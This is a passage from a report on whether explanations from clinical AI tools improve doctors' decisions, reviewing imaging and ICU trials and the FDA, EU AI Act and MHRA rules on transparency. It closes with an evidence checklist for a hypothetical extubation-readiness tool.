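The most encouraging recent evidence comes from a brain scan trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* and described by Yesil (2026) in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. In the trial, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head scans with no AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and marks on the scan. The AI's advice was right for 80% of the scans. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), which appears to be an earlier report of the same trial, adds that participants saw every scan in all three conditions, in separate sessions and in random order.

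Compared with no advice, correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. A reader who would be right 75% of the time unaided would then be right about 85% of the time. This figure combines the benefit of being told the right answer with the benefit of the marks, and it excludes the scans on which the AI was wrong. Gaube and colleagues also found that the marks reduced under-reliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding. That is better evidence for the marks themselves, but their summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

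The researchers also found that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This may partly reflect the mix of cases, because each reader had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only ten to accept wrong advice. A reader who rejected 15% of the correct advice and accepted half of the wrong advice would make six mistakes by rejecting advice and five by accepting it.

An earlier experiment with X-rays supports the same conclusion. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* that physicians were most accurate when advice labelled as coming from an AI included marks on the image. Physicians who were not radiologists benefited considerably. But all of the advice was correct, so the experiment could not have detected over-reliance.

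A few studies with positive results did include a poor system. Gambetti and colleagues describe one in which radiologists worked with either an accurate or an inaccurate AI. With explanations, those using the accurate AI learned more, and those using the inaccurate one picked up fewer false lessons. Few tests measure this effect on learning, which is a different benefit from better immediate decisions.

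### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments that tested advice with and without an explanation.

| Study | Users and task | Explanation | Wrong advice | What the explanation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Intensive-care doctors choosing doses | Important inputs | No agreed right answer | No extra influence |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Mostly sonographers, on an unfamiliar task | Similar parts of past images | The model's own errors | Small gain, not significant |
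| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians diagnosing breathing failure | Heat maps | Biased models | Little protection from bias |
| Gaube and colleagues, brain scans | Radiologists and novices | Marks on the scan | 20% | Less rejection of right advice |
| Gaube and colleagues, X-rays | Radiologists and other physicians | Marks on the X-ray | None | Better accuracy, mainly for non-radiologists |
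| Xu and colleagues, as reported by HospiMedica | Clinicians diagnosing skin disease | Similar images, heat maps or text | Some | Clinicians did best without it |

The task probably accounts for much of the variation. When a brain scan is marked, the reader can look at the marked spot and check whether there is blood. A doctor can't check a dose in the same way from a list of the inputs that influenced it, because knowing that blood pressure mattered does not show that the dose is right. Extubation falls between the two, because a consultant can check a fall in blood oxygen but not whether the model gave it the right weight.

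An explanation can only add what its users lack, so it matters who they are. A mark on an X-ray helps someone who does not know where to look more than it helps a radiologist. Novices in the brain-scan trial also found the marks more useful than experts did.

Explanations from the same kind of software can affect clinicians' decisions differently depending on their format. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested language-model explanations with radiologists. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the study, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The list is the more familiar format in medicine, so a familiar format is not necessarily safe.

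Finally, the studies differ in how much of the advice was wrong and how obvious the errors were. In the X-ray experiment, agreeing with the advice was always right, and the simulation used errors that most intensive-care doctors would spot. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation has influenced how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Explanations did not have that influence in the 86-doctor study, but little in the table contradicts the rest of the conclusion.

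### Why ratings cannot replace a test of decisions

Asking clinicians whether an explanation is useful is much easier than measuring what they do with it. In the 86-doctor study, participants rated the explanations at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that such ratings are a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

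In the gestational-age study, participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve in accuracy, with a strong correlation (−0.74) between helpfulness and the change in error. This seems to contradict the other study, but that study compared ratings with influence rather than with the change in error. A doctor might reasonably call an explanation useful because it exposed bad advice, and then follow the advice less. Ratings could therefore fail to predict influence and still indicate benefit.

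Ten participants are too few to rely on, though, and they gave their ratings after finishing the task, so a hospital could not have used those ratings to choose in advance who should see the explanations. A hospital also should not use ratings to judge whether a requirement about decisions has been met.

Much of the published evidence rests on opinions from small groups. One version of the literature survey by Gambetti and colleagues covers 17 studies, not the 31 mentioned earlier, and found that 12 of them had fewer than 30 participants. The studies most often used surveys, and most interactions took place in simulated settings.

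### From simulation to the ward

In a simulation, a mistake harms nobody and the doctor rarely has another patient waiting. Festor and colleagues put no time pressure on their participants. The 86-doctor study used written cases, so doctors could not watch how a patient responded to treatment, which is how they would normally discover a wrong dose. Yesil adds that interruptions, fatigue and fear of legal liability could worsen both over-reliance and under-reliance.

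Most experiments also measure only first impressions. The Australian interviews in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* suggest that explanations matter most for building initial trust and become less important as clinicians get used to a tool. Consultants who read an explanation carefully in a one-hour test may no longer read it by the third month of use.

Good results before deployment do not guarantee good results afterwards. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but made patients' outcomes worse in use.

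A hospital should therefore introduce the system in stages. It can first run the model without showing anyone the output, to learn how often the model is wrong on its own wards. A small live study can follow. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* cites DECIDE-AI, a guideline for such early studies, which recommends examining how the tool fits into work and what burdens it creates, as well as its accuracy. For extubation, that would include whether nurses can act on the messages and whether consultants still open the explanation on the evening round.

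Only a randomised trial on real wards can show whether the explanation benefits patients. It should compare the output alone with the output and explanation, and randomise whole units, because a consultant who learns something from one patient's explanation will apply it to the next. The main outcomes should be failed extubations and days on the ventilator, considered together, since a unit can reduce failures by waiting longer to extubate. Researchers cannot plant dangerous advice for real patients, so they have to wait for the system's own mistakes and identify them afterwards.

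A trial able to detect a fall in failed extubations from 10% to 8% would need about 3,200 extubations in each arm, and more to allow for differences between units. By comparison, Jaber and colleagues followed 1,514 extubations across 26 units. A single hospital therefore cannot expect to prove that an explanation prevents failed extubations.

The hospital can still record each consultant's first decision, the advice, the final decision and the outcome, and compare these records with the results of the simulation. If consultants are much more likely than in the simulation to accept a "ready" score for a patient who goes on to fail, the hospital should return to showing only the measurements until it knows why.

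## Meeting the rules for medical software

A hospital can set its own requirements for explanations, but it also has to follow the law. Software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients often counts as a medical device. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all expect developers to tell clinicians what a recommendation is based on. The texts below do not require proof that this information improves clinicians' decisions.

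### United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from device regulation. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and devices, on how it interprets the exemption. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it later that month. Its commissioner said the revision would cut unnecessary regulation, but *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, finds that many existing policies remain.

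To qualify for the exemption, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

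The fourth criterion is effectively a rule about explanations. The FDA recommends meeting it with software or documents that identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. For each patient, the output should include relevant facts and identify missing or unexpected data. Developers should avoid "information overload" by putting the most decision-relevant information first and offering further detail. This advice is close to this report's definition of salience.

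One example in the guidance is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly stated its purpose and users. It still fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians cannot tell which facts it took from the record, whether the validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Software for time-critical decisions also fails, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it says can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss something the software did not flag. Urgency makes both errors more likely. The guidance gives examples of "time-critical" decisions but does not define the term. For example, software that uses routine data to estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke may be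 exempt from regulation, but software that predicts such an event within 24 hours is not.

Even an excellent explanation would probably not exempt the extubation tool from regulation as a device. The FDA treats repeated measurements as a pattern, and its examples of devices include software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings to warn of deterioration. A tool that recalculates readiness between ward rounds and messages the nurse is very similar. The proposed alarm is also time-critical, because it must reach the nurse within a minute.

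A simpler tool that scored one set of measurements at the morning round would be more likely to meet the first criterion, but "extubate" could still fail the third because it is a specific treatment directive. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Otherwise, the agency favours lists of options. The sepsis trial described earlier gives little support for that preference, since lists did not protect physicians' judgement.

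The FDA's detailed advice on explanations therefore helps determine which software falls outside device regulation, but it does not set a standard for regulated software. Developers of regulated tools can still use the advice as a checklist.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, concludes that this rule covers the vast majority of such devices, including decision support software.

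*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires that organisations using a high-risk system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", and relevant and comprehensible to those organisations. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers from the appliedAI Institute, notes that explanation techniques can help meet these requirements.

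Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Article 26 requires the hospital, as the deployer, to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to competent people.

None of these articles applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A device model already on the market by then can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. A hospital that buys an extubation tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the developer ever having to comply with Articles 13 and 14. If the hospital wants those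 protections, it should write them into the contract.

The rules may also change again before 2028. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that developers do not have to meet the same requirement twice. A separate Commission proposal would stop the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices, according to Osborne Clarke, another law firm. The EU's existing device law applies in the meantime.

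### United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats AI systems intended for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring as medical devices. It has also published transparency principles jointly with the FDA and Health Canada. MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) offers these principles as non-binding considerations for developers.

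The principles suggest giving targeted information at a particular stage of the work, such as a high-risk step, or when certain inputs or outputs appear. The extubation tool could follow this by reminding the consultant, just before they confirm a decision, that the score does not account for cough or secretions. Developers should also study users and their workplaces, choose a suitable level of detail, and arrange information by importance or in the order that best supports the decision.

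The principles recommend explaining how a model reaches its output when this information is "available and easily understood". A developer whose neural network is hard to explain could therefore omit the explanation and still follow the principles.

The MHRA also convened an expert group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) reports on the group's four workshops, which examined three models that predicted heart attacks from the records of 10,000 synthetic patients. The regulators preferred simpler models if they performed about as well. The group considered the random forest, which combines many decision trees, easier to interpret than the neural network, and its high-risk predictions were also correct more often (83% compared with 43%).

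Regulators and clinicians wanted different explanations. The regulators mainly wanted to know which inputs a model relied on overall. They showed little interest in why it reached a particular decision, as long as clinicians could use the explanation safely. Clinicians valued explanations of individual predictions, but found the LIME charts confusing and too slow for a busy clinic.

In one example, a neural network classified a low-risk patient as high-risk with 97% confidence, and the chart explaining the prediction listed clinically valid reasons, including age, kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat. A clinician could have checked every reason and still accepted the wrong prediction.

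In a pilot study, eight other clinicians diagnosed ten patients from their records, then saw the network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. Most of the clinicians initially disagreed with the network on six patients, and changed their diagnosis to match the network's for five of them. Four of those changes seem to have been corrections. In the fifth, they accepted the network's wrong prediction that a high-risk patient was low-risk, which the regulators saw as a sign of automation bias or poorly calibrated trust.

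The pilot cannot support Alattal and colleagues' claim that the explanations improved overall accuracy, because the clinicians never saw predictions without explanations. With only two wrong predictions, it also provides little evidence about how often clinicians would accept bad advice.

The expert group recommends using the simplest model that performs well enough, comparing several models, and having clinicians check which inputs each depends on. Developers should document the patients for whom a model performs poorly and investigate mistakes it makes with high confidence. Clinicians also need training in when to reject a model's advice. Developers have no legal duty to follow these recommendations.

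### How the rules match the four aims

| Source | Salience | Timeliness | Amount of support | Independent judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Most decision-relevant information first | Time-critical software cannot use the exemption | Support a decision without directing it | Clinician can review the basis of the advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Relevant, concise instructions | Not specified | Not specified | Users can interpret the output |
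| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Not specified | People can oversee the system while it is in use | Oversight matches the risk and the system's autonomy | Users can stay aware of automation bias and overrule the system |
| Joint principles from the MHRA | Order and detail suited to the user | Information at the right stage or on a trigger | State how the output should affect the clinician's judgement | Give the model's logic when available |
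| Expert group, from Alattal and colleagues | Clear charts that highlight the main features | Quick enough for clinical work | AI supports clinicians and does not replace them | Train clinicians to know when to reject advice |

### Available is not the same as used

Most of these provisions concern what the developer provides or makes possible. The FDA allows much of the information to appear in accompanying documents, and says that developers may need usability testing only "in some cases". Article 14 requires that people be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this does not ensure that they will. The July 2026 regulation also relaxed a separate duty on training, so that developers and hospitals must support their staff's understanding of AI but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

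A vendor could therefore put the warning about cough and secretions on page 30 of a manual and the reasons for the score behind a button. A consultant could review the basis of the advice, but if nobody reads either on the evening round, the explanation cannot improve any decision. Even if someone does read it, it might not help much, as in the experiment with biased models described earlier.

The FDA comes closer to considering what clinicians will actually do when it addresses urgent decisions. It assumes that a clinician without enough time will not review the advice properly, but a clinician who has time may not do so either.

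None of the texts fully explains why regulators require only that explanations be available, but they suggest some reasons. The US exemption depends on what the software is *intended* to enable, so the FDA has little basis for also testing whether decisions improve. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), from an industry group, also notes that the FDA's guidance does not regulate clinical practice. On that view, whether a consultant reads the explanation is up to the hospital and the profession.

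Regulators also have to write rules that cover very different products. The joint principles say that the right information depends on a device's risks, its benefits and its users' needs, and the FDA lets developers propose other ways to meet its fourth criterion. EU legislators softened the training duty partly because strict obligations are costly for smaller companies.

These are good reasons not to require a trial of patient outcomes for every explanation, especially since a trial for extubation would need thousands of patients. They apply less strongly to a simulated test with a few dozen clinicians, which a vendor could run before selling the system.

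### Evidence to keep on file

A developer should keep one file with both the evidence the rules require and the evidence a careful hospital will want. For the extubation tool, the file could contain the following.

| Evidence | What it should show | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who uses each function, for which patients and decisions, and whether it is time-critical | FDA guidance, joint principles |
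| Inputs and gaps | How staff obtain each input, what happens if one is missing, and that the score ignores cough and secretions | FDA guidance |
| Development and validation | Where the data came from, whether the validation data were independent, and which patients the model serves poorly | FDA guidance, joint principles, expert group |
| Choice of model | Results for simpler models, and clinicians' review of the inputs each relied on | Expert group |
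| Checks on the explanation | That stated facts match the record and stated reasons affect the score | Hospital |
| Usability test | That consultants and nurses find and understand the reasons in the time they have | FDA guidance in some cases, hospital |
| Decision test | Decisions with and without the explanation, reported separately for right and wrong advice | Hospital |
| Oversight and training | Who can overrule or stop the system, and what training they received | AI Act from August 2028 |
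| Monitoring | Errors, overruled advice, how often clinicians open the explanation, and every update | Joint principles, hospital |

Developers who claim the US exemption should also record how each function meets all four criteria, because one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. In the EU, developers should record when they first sold each model and every later design change, since a significant change can end its exemption from the new requirements.

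Each document should name the software version it covers. If the developers retrain the model or redesign the screen, earlier usability or decision test results may no longer apply to what clinicians see, so the developers should repeat the affected tests before release.
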